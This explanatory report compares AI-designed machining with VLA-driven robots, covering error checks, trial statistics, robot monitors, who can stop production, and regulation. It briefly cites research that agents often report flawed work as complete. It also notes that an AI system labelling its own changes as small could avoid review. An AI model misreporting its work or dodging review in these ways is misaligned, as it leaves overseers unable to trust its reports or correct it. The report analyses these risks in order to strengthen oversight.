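Production without human labour needs both design software and robots, but its timing will probably depend on progress in robots or other physical machines. Automating a single plant is much easier than automating a whole economy. FANUC's robot-building plant already runs unsupervised for weeks, so a plant that does the same under AI-written programs could plausibly exist by around 2030 if its product is predictable. People would still have to repair it and supply its materials, and replacing them would mean automating mines, transport, construction and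 maintenance. Erdil's 2040 is a reasonable middle estimate for that, but the evidence is too limited to rule out either Cotra's estimate of ten years or Lee's of fifty.

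## Which route's errors are easier to catch?

Errors in designs and machine programs are usually easier to catch before they do damage, because the file is complete before the machine moves. People and software can measure it, simulate it and test it on one part. A VLA generates the robot's movements during the work, so a company must rely on repeated trials, alarms and physical limits. The software route loses this advantage when a design has a fault that nobody thought to check for. Such a fault goes into every copy and may show up only when the product is in use, whereas many robot errors are obvious at once.

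### What can a company check beforehand?

A shop can check the bracket's files in several ways before it cuts all twenty blocks:

| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the CAD model | A missing screw hole or a 39 mm motor opening | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
| Simulate the cutting | A full-speed move into the metal | A clamp that is missing from the simulation |
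| Compare the program with an earlier version | An unexpected change to a bolt hole | An error that was already in the earlier version |
| Run the program in the air above the block | A move outside the machine's range | Bending and vibration |
| Cut and measure one bracket | A motor opening that is too wide | A cutter that wears out by the tenth bracket |

Software can measure a B-rep directly. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a description of a part and write short programs to test whether a CAD model matched it. For the bracket, one test might count the through-holes. It would find six instead of seven if a screw hole were missing. That error lowers the score by less than a fifth under CAD-from-Code's formula.

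The researchers also had language models break correct designs on purpose, for example by changing a dimension or removing a feature. They used some of the broken designs to improve the tests and kept others back to evaluate them. The finished tests caught 73% of the unseen faults when the part's description was brief and 79% when it was detailed. Automatic tests are therefore a useful filter, but these missed more than a fifth of the faults.

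Comparing versions of a program works best for small changes. If an engineer moves one bolt hole, only the lines for that hole should change. An AI system that rewrites the whole program might change thousands of lines to move the same hole, and the shop would then learn more by comparing the two simulated parts.

Cutting one bracket is a strong test because the mill will repeat the same programmed movements for the other nineteen. But the result applies only to that set-up. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* warns that even small changes to the machine, tools, material or fixtures can invalidate settings that used to work.

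A VLA is also a file, but it contains billions of learned numbers instead of a list of movements. Developers can feed recorded camera images to a new version of the model and compare its movements with the old version's. But this works only for a moment, because once the new version moves differently, the camera would see different images from the recorded ones. With a model such as π0.7, even identical images can produce different movements, because the model starts from random numbers when it generates each chunk of movements.

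### Proving that a tool will not hit a clamp

A simulation shows what happens if the machine follows its program exactly. In May 2026, Yeonseok Lee of the Korean company SLING AI proposed a way to prove that a program is free of collisions even if the machine strays slightly, in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*. The method uses separation logic, which computer scientists developed to prove that parts of a program do not interfere with each other's memory. Lee treats the space inside a machine tool like computer memory, so that no location can belong to two objects.

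The method has five steps:

1. Divide the workspace into small cells and label each one as tool, stock (the metal to be cut), environment (clamps and other fixed objects) or empty.
2. For each line of G-code, find all the cells that the tool would pass through, known as its swept volume. A cutting move (`G01`, the same as `G1`) follows a straight line. In a full-speed move (`G00`), the axes may not move in step, so the method uses the whole box between the start and the end.
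3. Pad this volume on all sides by a safety margin to allow for small errors in the machine's movement.
4. Check for shared cells. A full-speed move must not touch the environment or the stock. A cutting move may pass through stock, which then becomes empty, but must not touch the environment.
5. If there is a conflict, draw the smallest box around the shared cells and send it to the language model with the line number. The model rewrites the move, and the check starts again.

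In symbols, a full-speed move is safe if:

V ∩ (E ∪ S) = ∅

The formula means that the padded swept volume V shares no cells with the environment E or the stock S.

Lee gives an example with a single row of cells, numbered 0 to 10. The stock is in cells 4 to 6, a clamp is in cells 8 and 9, and the tool is one cell wide and starts at 0. The command `G00 X3` passes the check because cells 1 to 3 are empty. `G01 X6` also passes, and cells 4 to 6 become empty as the tool cuts them. A mistaken `G00 X9` would then take the tool through cells 7, 8 and 9, so the check fails at the clamp before the machine has moved. With one cell of padding, `G00 X7` would also fail, because the padded tool would reach cell 8.

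Returning the box to the model should make the error easier to fix than a collision warning alone would. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, which adds the language model to Lee's method, gives an example message with the conflict's limits in X, Y and Z and a suggestion to raise the tool before moving it sideways.

The demonstration so far covers much less than the proposal. A program read the STEP file of a NIST test part and listed its 139 surfaces, with the position and radius of each cylinder. Lee uses one cylinder as an example of a clamp, but a part's STEP file normally contains no clamps, so a shop would have to add them. Lee says experimental validation is ongoing and plans to compare the method with commercial simulators. That comparison matters because a simulator could also pad its tool, and it is not yet clear that the proof would catch more collisions in practice.

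A proof also says nothing about errors in the facts that people give it:

- **Clamps.** If the setter puts a clamp 20 mm from its recorded position, the proof is about a different set-up.
- **Offsets.** If the stored length of the drill is wrong, the real drill is not where the proof has it.
- **Margin.** The user chooses the padding. If the machine strays further than that, the proof no longer applies.
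- **Types of movement.** Lee's rules cover straight cutting moves and full-speed moves, but not the arc commands that a mill might use to cut the motor opening.

The rules may also need revision because, after a cut, they mark all the stock inside the padded volume as empty, although the real cutter is smaller. With a 2 mm margin, they would mark a 3 mm wall between two slots as empty, and the check would then allow a full-speed move through it.

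Cell size is a practical problem. A workspace 500 mm on each side contains 125 million cells if each is 1 mm wide, but 125 trillion if each is 0.01 mm wide. Coarse cells may be good enough for avoiding clamps, which are usually several millimetres away, but they are too large for checking the bracket's 0.025 mm tolerance.

The method does not verify the part's shape. It allows a cutting move to remove any stock, so a program that cut away the whole block would pass. A shop would still need a simulator like MillBill's to compare the result with the design, so the proof is best seen as an extra check against one expensive kind of error.

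### How many trials does a robot need?

No comparable proof exists for a VLA loading a vice, so the developer has to run trials. Suppose the robot fails with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

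The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, the trials take this long:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or more | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | 30,000 | 250 hours |

The 250 hours are more than ten days of continuous work, not counting the time to reset the scene. A single failure would raise the number of trials required from 30,000 to about 47,000.

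The robot must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 attempts on average would complete 30,000 attempts without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it must fail no more than about once in 285,000 attempts.

Published tests are usually far too small for such claims. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), researchers typically compare robot models on 20 to 30 real trials. A model that succeeded in all 30 could still have a failure rate of almost 10%. By the same calculation, Generalist's run of more than 1,800 blocks would put the failure rate below about 1 in 600, if the company had planned to publish the run whatever the result.

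Small tests also can't reliably show which of two models is better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that it takes about 356 independent trials per model to distinguish a 60% success rate from 70%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough reduced the number of trials by up to 70% compared with fixed-size tests. Even with early stopping, developers still need thousands of attempts to show that a failure is rare.

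The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue in a workshop. If a robot leaves one block in the wrong place, it may have trouble with the next. For this reason, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulated test of industrial robots, recommends treating a whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence between jobs. A developer who counts every job as a separate trial will be too confident in the result.

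The result is also limited to the conditions the developer tested. Suppose a robot loads ten kinds of block 3,000 times each without a failure. The 30,000 trials are good evidence about those ten kinds. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the evidence for a claim about new objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. After succeeding on all ten kinds, the robot could still fail on about a quarter of all other kinds of block. A new lamp, gripper or model version could also make the old trials less relevant.

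The AI system that writes machine programs has a failure rate too, and measuring it precisely would also take thousands of parts. But a shop doesn't need that rate to decide whether to run a particular program, because it can check the program itself.

### Watching a robot while it works

Many robot errors get easier to see as the movement continues. In simulated examples from *ReAP* (2026), a mug tilts as the robot puts it down, and a gripper turns too far as it closes on an object. The paper's monitor has one component that checks the images for signs of failure and another that predicts risk from the robot's planned actions. The second component raised the alarm first for the mug and was the only one to react to the gripper, so planned actions can reveal some errors before the images do.

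A robot's plans can also be a warning if they keep changing. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) compare each action chunk with the unused part of the previous one. The two should roughly match where they overlap if the task is going well, so large, repeated differences suggest a problem. A second signal compares the model's internal activity with its activity on the training data, which can reveal an unfamiliar situation even when the arm is moving smoothly. In tests on six real tasks, each signal worked well on some, and the combination worked on nearly all.

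Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, instead estimate how much of the task is left. They train a simple formula to read this from the VLA's internal activity, using only successful demonstrations. The alarm score is:

score = estimated share of the task remaining − (1 − t/T)

Here t is the time since the start and T is the average length of a successful attempt. If loading a block normally takes 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the estimate is that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold.

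In simulation, this monitor caught 64% of failures by the end of the attempt but only 19% by the halfway point, with false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. On a real robot arm, it was good at detecting failures in stacking blocks. It did worse than guessing when the robot poured coffee beans, possibly because spilled beans take up so little of the image. Each task had only 20 attempts, so the results for single tasks are uncertain. Still, the monitor could also miss a metal chip under the bracket's block, since the robot would seem to be on schedule. A shop could catch that error without a better monitor by having the mill touch the block at several points with a measuring probe before cutting.

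An alarm is useful only if someone or something can respond in time. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation by returning a robot to saved moments before a failure and trying again from there. For one vision-language-action (VLA) model, only 14 of 66 failed attempts included a saved moment from which carrying on had a good chance of success. When the robot could also pause, back away and then continue, the number rose to 34. In the other 32 attempts, neither response was likely to work from any saved moment.

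False alarms can also cost more time than early alarms save. The researchers assumed that resetting the scene costs as much as ten normal attempts. Stopping a failed attempt at its very start then saves only 0.23 of a reset, while interrupting a successful one wastes about 1.24, including the cost of another try. With about 0.16 failures for every success, even a perfect failure detector breaks even at a false-alarm rate of:

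0.16 × 0.23 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 3%

One real monitor had a false-alarm rate of 7.25%. Because it also raised alarms late and missed some failures, it would have been useful only if that rate were below about 1%. Using it was therefore worse than letting the robot continue until time ran out.

This calculation includes only time, and every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. In a workshop, a failure might break a cutter or injure someone, and preventing that would justify many more false alarms. The result therefore supports setting an alarm's sensitivity according to the harm an error could do, rather than doing without monitors.

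**Limits on movement.** A company can also limit the harm a robot does without predicting its errors. A separate controller can cap the arm's speed and force, regardless of what the VLA outputs. Halving the speed reduces the energy of a collision to a quarter. The controller can also check each action chunk against forbidden areas before the arm moves, much as Lee's method checks a line of G-code. However, it can check only about a second ahead, and only for obstacles whose positions are known.

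Fences and scanners can keep people out of a protected zone around the robot. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot takes half a second to stop, a scanner has to detect the person at least 0.8 metres away, plus the distance the arm could travel in that half second. These measures protect people better than they protect the product, because a robot can clamp a block crookedly while staying within every limit.

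### Faults that pass every check

Checks on the software route catch only the errors they were designed to detect. A CAD program that runs without errors may still describe a useless product. In *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark for multi-part products, 77% of GPT-5.5's CAD programs ran, but only 35% met all the requirements for geometry, structure, connections and function. Comparing shapes cannot reliably replace checking function, because a common measure of shape similarity can give a correct assembly a worse score than one that lacks essential components (*ASSEMCAD*, 2026).

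A test of function can also leave out a condition that matters. Suppose an AI system designs the bracket to carry the motor's weight, and a simulation confirms that it will. If nobody told the system that the motor vibrates, the design might have a thin inner corner that cracks after six months. Every bracket would still match the drawing and pass inspection. Similarly, the simulation that guided the agent in the stent redesign left out crimping.

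A hidden design fault affects every part in the batch. If a robot ruins one part in 1,000, and a design system puts a hidden fault into one design in 1,000, both ruin an average of ten parts per batch when each design is used for a batch of 10,000. But the robot's failures are spread through the batch, so the factory has a chance to notice the first few and fix the cause. The design system usually ruins nothing but occasionally ruins all 10,000 parts, and the fault may not be found until customers have installed them. A recall would then cost far more than scrapping ten parts.

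Better AI could make the remaining errors harder to find. In *CADWorld* (2026), which tested agents that operate FreeCAD, weaker agents often failed to produce a valid file. Stronger agents got further and increasingly made errors in the CAD model's structure, geometry or process. Any program can reject an invalid file, but finding a hole in the wrong place takes a much more specific test. Gao and colleagues found that agents often report flawed work as complete, so the agent's own report is little help.

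Human review has limits too. Reading a 50,000-line program at one line a second would take almost 14 hours, so a reviewer will usually watch a simulation instead. If the simulation is missing a clamp, the reviewer is unlikely to notice a collision with it either. A reviewer who has approved a hundred good programs may also stop looking closely.

Reviewers can do better when they review something short enough to understand, such as CAM Assist's list of operations. Software can also filter what reaches them. In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, a separate "critic" agent checks each recommendation against physical limits and its sources, and passes unclear cases to a person. A company could test its reviewers the way Mallis and colleagues tested their programs, by deliberately adding faulty files and counting how many the reviewers approve.

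Robot errors are usually easier to see than design software errors, and they usually affect fewer parts. If a robot drops one of twenty brackets, a worker can see it on the floor, and the other nineteen are unaffected. But some robot errors are hidden, such as a screw that isn't tight enough. Errors can also spread when many robots run the same model, as 500 of Amazon's do. If an update made grippers close too early on shiny metal, every robot that installed it might start dropping parts on the same day.

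A fleet also makes such errors quicker to find. A hundred robots could complete 30,000 attempts in two and a half hours, although attempts with the same model and similar blocks would not be fully independent. A company can install an update on a few robots first and go back to the old version if failures rise. It can also test a new bracket design by selling a small batch first, but it might wait six months for the first crack.

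## Who can approve, refuse or stop what AI makes by each route?

On the software route, several people can refuse a part before anyone cuts metal, but if one shop refuses, the customer can send the same file to another. On the robot route, someone standing next to the robot can stop it in about a second, and the company that runs the fleet may be able to stop hundreds at once. Most of the rules in force or pending in December 2026 protect people from machines or keep certain products off the market. They rarely address whether an AI system made a good decision about the product.

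### Who can stop a part

| Who | What they can see | When they can act |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who signs off the design | The requirements, the CAD model and any simulations | Hours or days before cutting |
| Programmer who releases the program | The toolpath and the simulated cut | Minutes or hours before cutting |
| Machine operator | The real block, clamps and cutter | Within a second or so, once the machine is moving |
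| Contract manufacturer | The file, the drawing and the customer's details | Hours or days, before accepting the order |
| Material supplier | The material, the quantity and the buyer | Days, before delivery |
| Certifier or regulator | Test results, documents and samples | Weeks or months before sale, or by a recall afterwards |

The engineer is in the best position to judge the bracket, because the others may never see the requirements. In the United States, the engineer's sign-off is usually required by the company's own rules, since most states let manufacturers' engineers design products without a professional licence. A company can therefore drop the sign-off for an ordinary part, or give it to software, without breaking the law.

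The operator can notice things that no file contains, such as a loose clamp, but has very little time to act. Suppose a drilling program contains the mistaken line `G0 Z-5`, which sends the drill at full speed to 5 mm below the top of the block. At 500 mm a second, a drill that starts 50 mm above the block hits it in a tenth of a second, before anyone could press a button. Setters therefore often run a new program one line at a time, at reduced speed. The controller shows how far the tool still has to travel, so a setter who sees 55 mm on the screen and a 50 mm gap above the block can stop the machine.

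A contract manufacturer has more time but knows less about what the part is for. It might ask why the drawing gives no tolerance for the motor opening, but it can't tell that the motor vibrates. A material supplier knows even less, because almost any workshop might order a block of aluminium. Suppliers are a useful check only for materials that are rare or that governments already control.

In the European Union, the company that builds the packaging machine assesses the risks of the whole machine and signs a declaration that it meets the safety rules. Nobody certifies the bracket separately, and most machines need no outside approval. A redesigned medical device such as a stent would need a much more demanding review before a doctor could implant it.

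At the third degree of AI control, where the AI system sends out its own instructions, the first two checks disappear. An online manufacturer may also quote the price with software, so the first person to look at the part could be the machinist who clamps the block.

### Who can stop a robot

| Who | What they can see | When they can act |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | The task, the workplace and the results of trials | Before the robot starts, or at any time by withdrawing it |
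| Developer of the robot model | Tests of a new version and reports from earlier ones | Before an update, or afterwards by restoring the old version |
| Fleet operator | Logs, alarms and camera images from many sites | Seconds or minutes, if the connection works |
| Worker beside the robot | The robot, the part and anyone nearby | About a second, with the emergency stop |
| Automatic safety controller | Speed, force and distance to people | A fraction of a second |

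With a robot, the site owner approves a task and a model version, because the movements don't exist yet. That approval can go out of date without any decision by the site. If the developer installs a new version overnight, the robot starts work in the morning with a model the owner hasn't tested. To keep control, the owner needs the right to refuse or delay updates.

One person can remotely supervise many robots but can't watch them all closely. With 30 robots, they can watch each for an average of two seconds a minute, so they have to rely on alarms.

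The connection that lets a company shut down its robots remotely might also let an intruder take control of them. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes incidents that the US government has cited. In one, somebody gained access to as many as 7,000 household robots, including camera images and maps of people's homes. Another involved a flaw in robots from the Chinese maker Unitree that let an attacker take over one robot and look for others nearby. An emergency stop wired into the robot is safer in this respect because it works without a network.

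### Safety rules for machinery

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess a short list of exceptions, including safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A safety function is one whose failure could put people at risk, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes near.

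Suppose a robot arm loads the vice that holds the bracket. If a neural network uses camera images to stop the arm for a person, an independent body may have to assess that network. The requirement does not apply to the VLA, the network that chooses the arm's movements, if an ordinary laser scanner performs the safety function instead. Robot makers therefore have a good reason to keep the VLA separate from the safety system, although the safety system protects only workers, not the product.

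The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems that work with some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct it at any time. If software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety decisions and keep it for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload, which would help investigators find out whether an accident followed an update.

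It is less clear how these rules apply to a VLA. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so lawyers could argue over whether the term covers a model that learned from data but does not change between updates. "Defined task" is also hard to apply to a robot sold mainly on its ability to take on new tasks.

The regulation barely covers the software route. It requires a mill to have guards and an emergency stop whether a person or an AI system wrote its program, but it does not require anyone to check that the program makes a good bracket.

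The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for robot makers and another for companies that build robots into a workplace. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but it strongly influences what customers and regulators accept. The 2025 revision specifies safety functions in more detail, adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could endanger people, and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with workers.

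The standard uses "collaborative" to describe a whole application, not a type of robot. An arm that is safe beside a person while carrying foam may be dangerous when carrying a sharp metal blank. A general-purpose robot that moves from packing to deburring may therefore need a new risk assessment even if it learned the new job in an hour, and the assessment would use up some of the time the robot was supposed to save.

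Emergency stops either cut a machine's power at once or bring it to a controlled halt before cutting the power. Both work for an arm on a fixed base, because its brakes hold it in place. A humanoid robot that loses power while standing will fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. It could crouch before the power is cut, but that takes time. Leaving the power on keeps it upright, but a faulty controller can then still drive its motors.

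An ISO working group is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Until the standard is finished, factories have no agreed definition of a safe stop for humanoids.

### Should a 3D printer refuse a file?

New York and California have passed laws that could require 3D printers to block files for firearm parts. The printer itself would block the file, even if nobody had reviewed the design. Neither law is specifically about AI, but the same kind of filter could stop a file that an AI system had sent straight to a printer.

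New York was first. Its governor signed the measure on 27 May 2026 as part of a budget bill, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, requires state agencies to convene a group of experts within 90 days of the law taking effect. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards for the blocking technology. The requirement would start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the group decides the technology isn't feasible yet, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026).

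California's law, signed on 26 September, depends on a standards body. According to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the process has four steps:

1. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice checks every quarter whether ASTM International has published a standard for the technology.
2. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is technically feasible, the department has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations.
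3. One year later, it becomes illegal to sell a printer in California without technology that meets the state's minimum performance standards.
4. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

Even if a suitable standard existed at the first check, the ban might not start until July 2030. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that existing machines are exempt. The ban covers any sale, so it might still affect second-hand printers, but it doesn't cover the mill that cuts the bracket.

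According to ABC News, the software would compare the shape and dimensions of each design with a library of firearm parts and reject close matches. Physna, which develops such software, says that searching by geometry is mature and ready for this use. But recognising a copy of a known file is much easier than judging an unfamiliar one. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both measures, nevertheless expects them to fail because criminals will change their designs or print elsewhere.

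False matches are the other main objection. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same geometry as ordinary parts. Stevenson concludes that ASTM will never publish a standard. That is too confident, since a standard could accept some errors, but even a low error rate would cause trouble. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and a filter catches 95% of these but also rejects 1% of ordinary jobs. In a million jobs, it would block:

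- **Gun parts:** 100 × 0.95 = 95
- **Ordinary parts:** 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

About 99% of the blocked jobs would be harmless. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could block only about one harmless job in 10,500. These numbers are invented, but the problem exists whenever forbidden files are rare. A workshop could handle a false match if a person could quickly overrule it, but an easy override would also help the people the law is meant to stop.

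Privacy is another concern. In *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls New York's requirement surveillance and censorship. The amount of surveillance would depend on the printer's design. A printer could compare files with a stored library and send nothing out, but the library would need regular updates. If the printer sent each file to an outside service, companies might worry about their confidential designs.

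The laws could have effects outside the two states. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that manufacturers will come under pressure to change their printers for every market. That seems plausible if the technology works, because a single model is simpler to make and sell. But California's requirement depends on conditions, and it is quite possible that it will never take effect.

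### US restrictions on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put foreign-produced mobile robots on its Covered List, which names equipment the government considers a national security risk. A group of national security agencies had made the decision, and the FCC (2026) was required to carry it out. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new products on the list cannot get it.

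The rule applies to robots made in any foreign country, although news reports described it as a ban aimed at China. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a robot counts as domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of the cost. Off-the-shelf products are exempt from the component requirement. The threshold rises in 2029, to 75% according to Morrison Foerster and 70% according to K&L Gates.

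The rule covers networked robots that move around, can operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including humanoids, robot dogs and some robot vacuum cleaners. It doesn't cover fixed industrial arms. A factory can therefore still import a new model of arm, bolt it down and run a VLA on it to load the bracket's vice, even though the rule restricts foreign humanoids that could do the same job.

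Companies can still import and sell robot models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners can keep using them, according to the agency's fact sheet (FCC, 2026). The rule doesn't affect federal government purchases.

Until at least January 2029, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software updates that reduce harm to consumers, including updates that fix security flaws or keep a robot working. It is less clear whether this covers a new model version that teaches the robot another job. Hardware changes need a separate waiver. The law firm Wiley reports in *Covered List Roundup* that the FCC granted the first one in October. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received a waiver for foreign-made factory robots.

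A maker can also apply to the Department of War for an exemption. According to Morrison Foerster, the maker must disclose its owners, list the robot's components and present a funded plan to move production to the United States. The department considers security risks, but none of these requirements measures whether the robot's AI can do its job reliably, and the rule does not restrict American-made humanoids even if they are unreliable.

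The restrictions could still slow the robot route in the United States. Chinese companies accounted for about 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). An analyst quoted there expects the ban to protect American developers from price competition without slowing China much. American researchers also use Chinese hardware, and Nvidia's reference humanoid design uses a Unitree body. K&L Gates says the FCC has proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company can import for research from 4,000 to 40.

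### Many workshops or a few fleets

Files are hard to control because copying them costs nothing. Suppose every workshop has a 95% chance of refusing an order that it ought to refuse, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of n workshops refuse is:

0.95ⁿ

If each workshop independently has a 95% chance of refusing an order, the chance that 50 workshops all refuse it is only about 8%. A customer who keeps asking will probably find one that accepts. A customer can also divide a product among several suppliers, as companies routinely do for ordinary reasons, and then no supplier sees the whole product. Contract manufacturers could share warnings about orders, but they would also have to share information about their customers.

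Robots are easier to find than design software. Customs officers can count them at the border, and each needs a place to work, electricity and repairs. But a count doesn't show which AI system controls them. Any of the world's five million industrial robots might run a script today and a vision-language-action (VLA) model next year.

Control over robots may also be concentrated in a few companies. According to ABC News, Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 humanoids sold in 2025, or over two-thirds between them. However, a robot's maker does not always run it. A university that buys a Unitree robot may install its own software, while Amazon runs about a million robots in its own warehouses.

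Regulators can intervene faster when one company operates the robots at many factories. If a robot model turns out to be dangerous, a regulator can call that fleet operator instead of visiting a thousand factories. But a mistake, a break-in or a bad decision at the operator can affect every site, and customers may have no other supplier ready. A factory is in a stronger position if it can stop its robots locally without the operator's permission and keep running an older version when it refuses an update.

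The companies that provide the strongest language models are a similar bottleneck for software. They can refuse a request or close an account, whichever workshop the customer planned to use. They cannot stop a customer from running an open model that the customer has already downloaded. For example, if a company ran MillBill's language model in-house, no outside provider could switch it off. A factory can also run an open robot model in-house, but it still has to get the robots.

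The two routes therefore suit different kinds of control. For design files, the most effective checks are those tied to responsibility for the finished product, since whoever sells it must answer for its faults. These checks do little about people who make things for their own use. Authorities and factory owners can act on robots directly, but they must also ensure that whoever can stop a fleet does not gain unchecked power to run it.

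### When AI does the reviewing

AI can produce programs faster than people can approve them. MillBill takes about 16 minutes per part, so one copy running around the clock could produce about 90 programs a day. A person who spent 15 minutes on each could review 32 in an eight-hour shift. A company with ten copies would need about 28 reviewers, or would have to shorten the reviews, check only a sample or use another AI system to review the programs.

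An AI reviewer has real advantages, since it can read every line and doesn't get tired. Its weakness is that it may misunderstand the same things as the system it reviews. Let f be the share of programs that contain a fault, and s the share of those faults that come from a misunderstanding common to both systems. The reviewer misses all of these, and it misses a share m of the rest. The share of all programs that are faulty and still pass is:

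f × [s + (1 − s) × m]

Suppose 1% of AI-written programs are faulty and an AI reviewer misses 10% of the faults it is able to recognise. If the writer and the reviewer share no misunderstandings, 10 faulty programs pass in every 10,000 written. If 40% of the faults come from shared misunderstandings, which the reviewer cannot recognise, 46 pass. Halving the reviewer's miss rate would reduce this only to 43, whereas halving the share of faults that come from shared misunderstandings would reduce it to 28. A company would therefore gain more from a reviewer that works differently than from a slightly more careful copy of the same model. A simulator, a measuring machine and a person who knows what the part is for all have different weaknesses from a language model.

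Human approval can also become a formality, especially if a manager counts approvals per hour. The signature still appears in the record, so the company may believe it has a safeguard after the review has stopped working.

Checks on robots can also become less careful over time. A site owner might test the first version of a model for a week, the second for a day and the tenth not at all. A worker who has reset a robot after many false alarms may start resetting it without looking at the part.

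One solution is to ask for fewer approvals and make each one more demanding. The bracket's designer might have to approve any change to the motor opening, while a new cutter for the outer edges would need only automatic checks. A robot owner could require fresh trials for a new task but accept a small update after a few robots had run it safely. The company would have to decide in advance which changes count as small. A person should make that decision, because an AI system that classified its own changes could avoid review by calling them small.

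Reviewers also need enough authority to stop the work. An operator who thinks a program looks wrong may have less information about it than the AI system has, and stopping the mill costs money. If the operator has to prove the fault before stopping the mill, the workpiece may already be ruined. A company that wants the operator to remain a real check has to accept some unnecessary stops.
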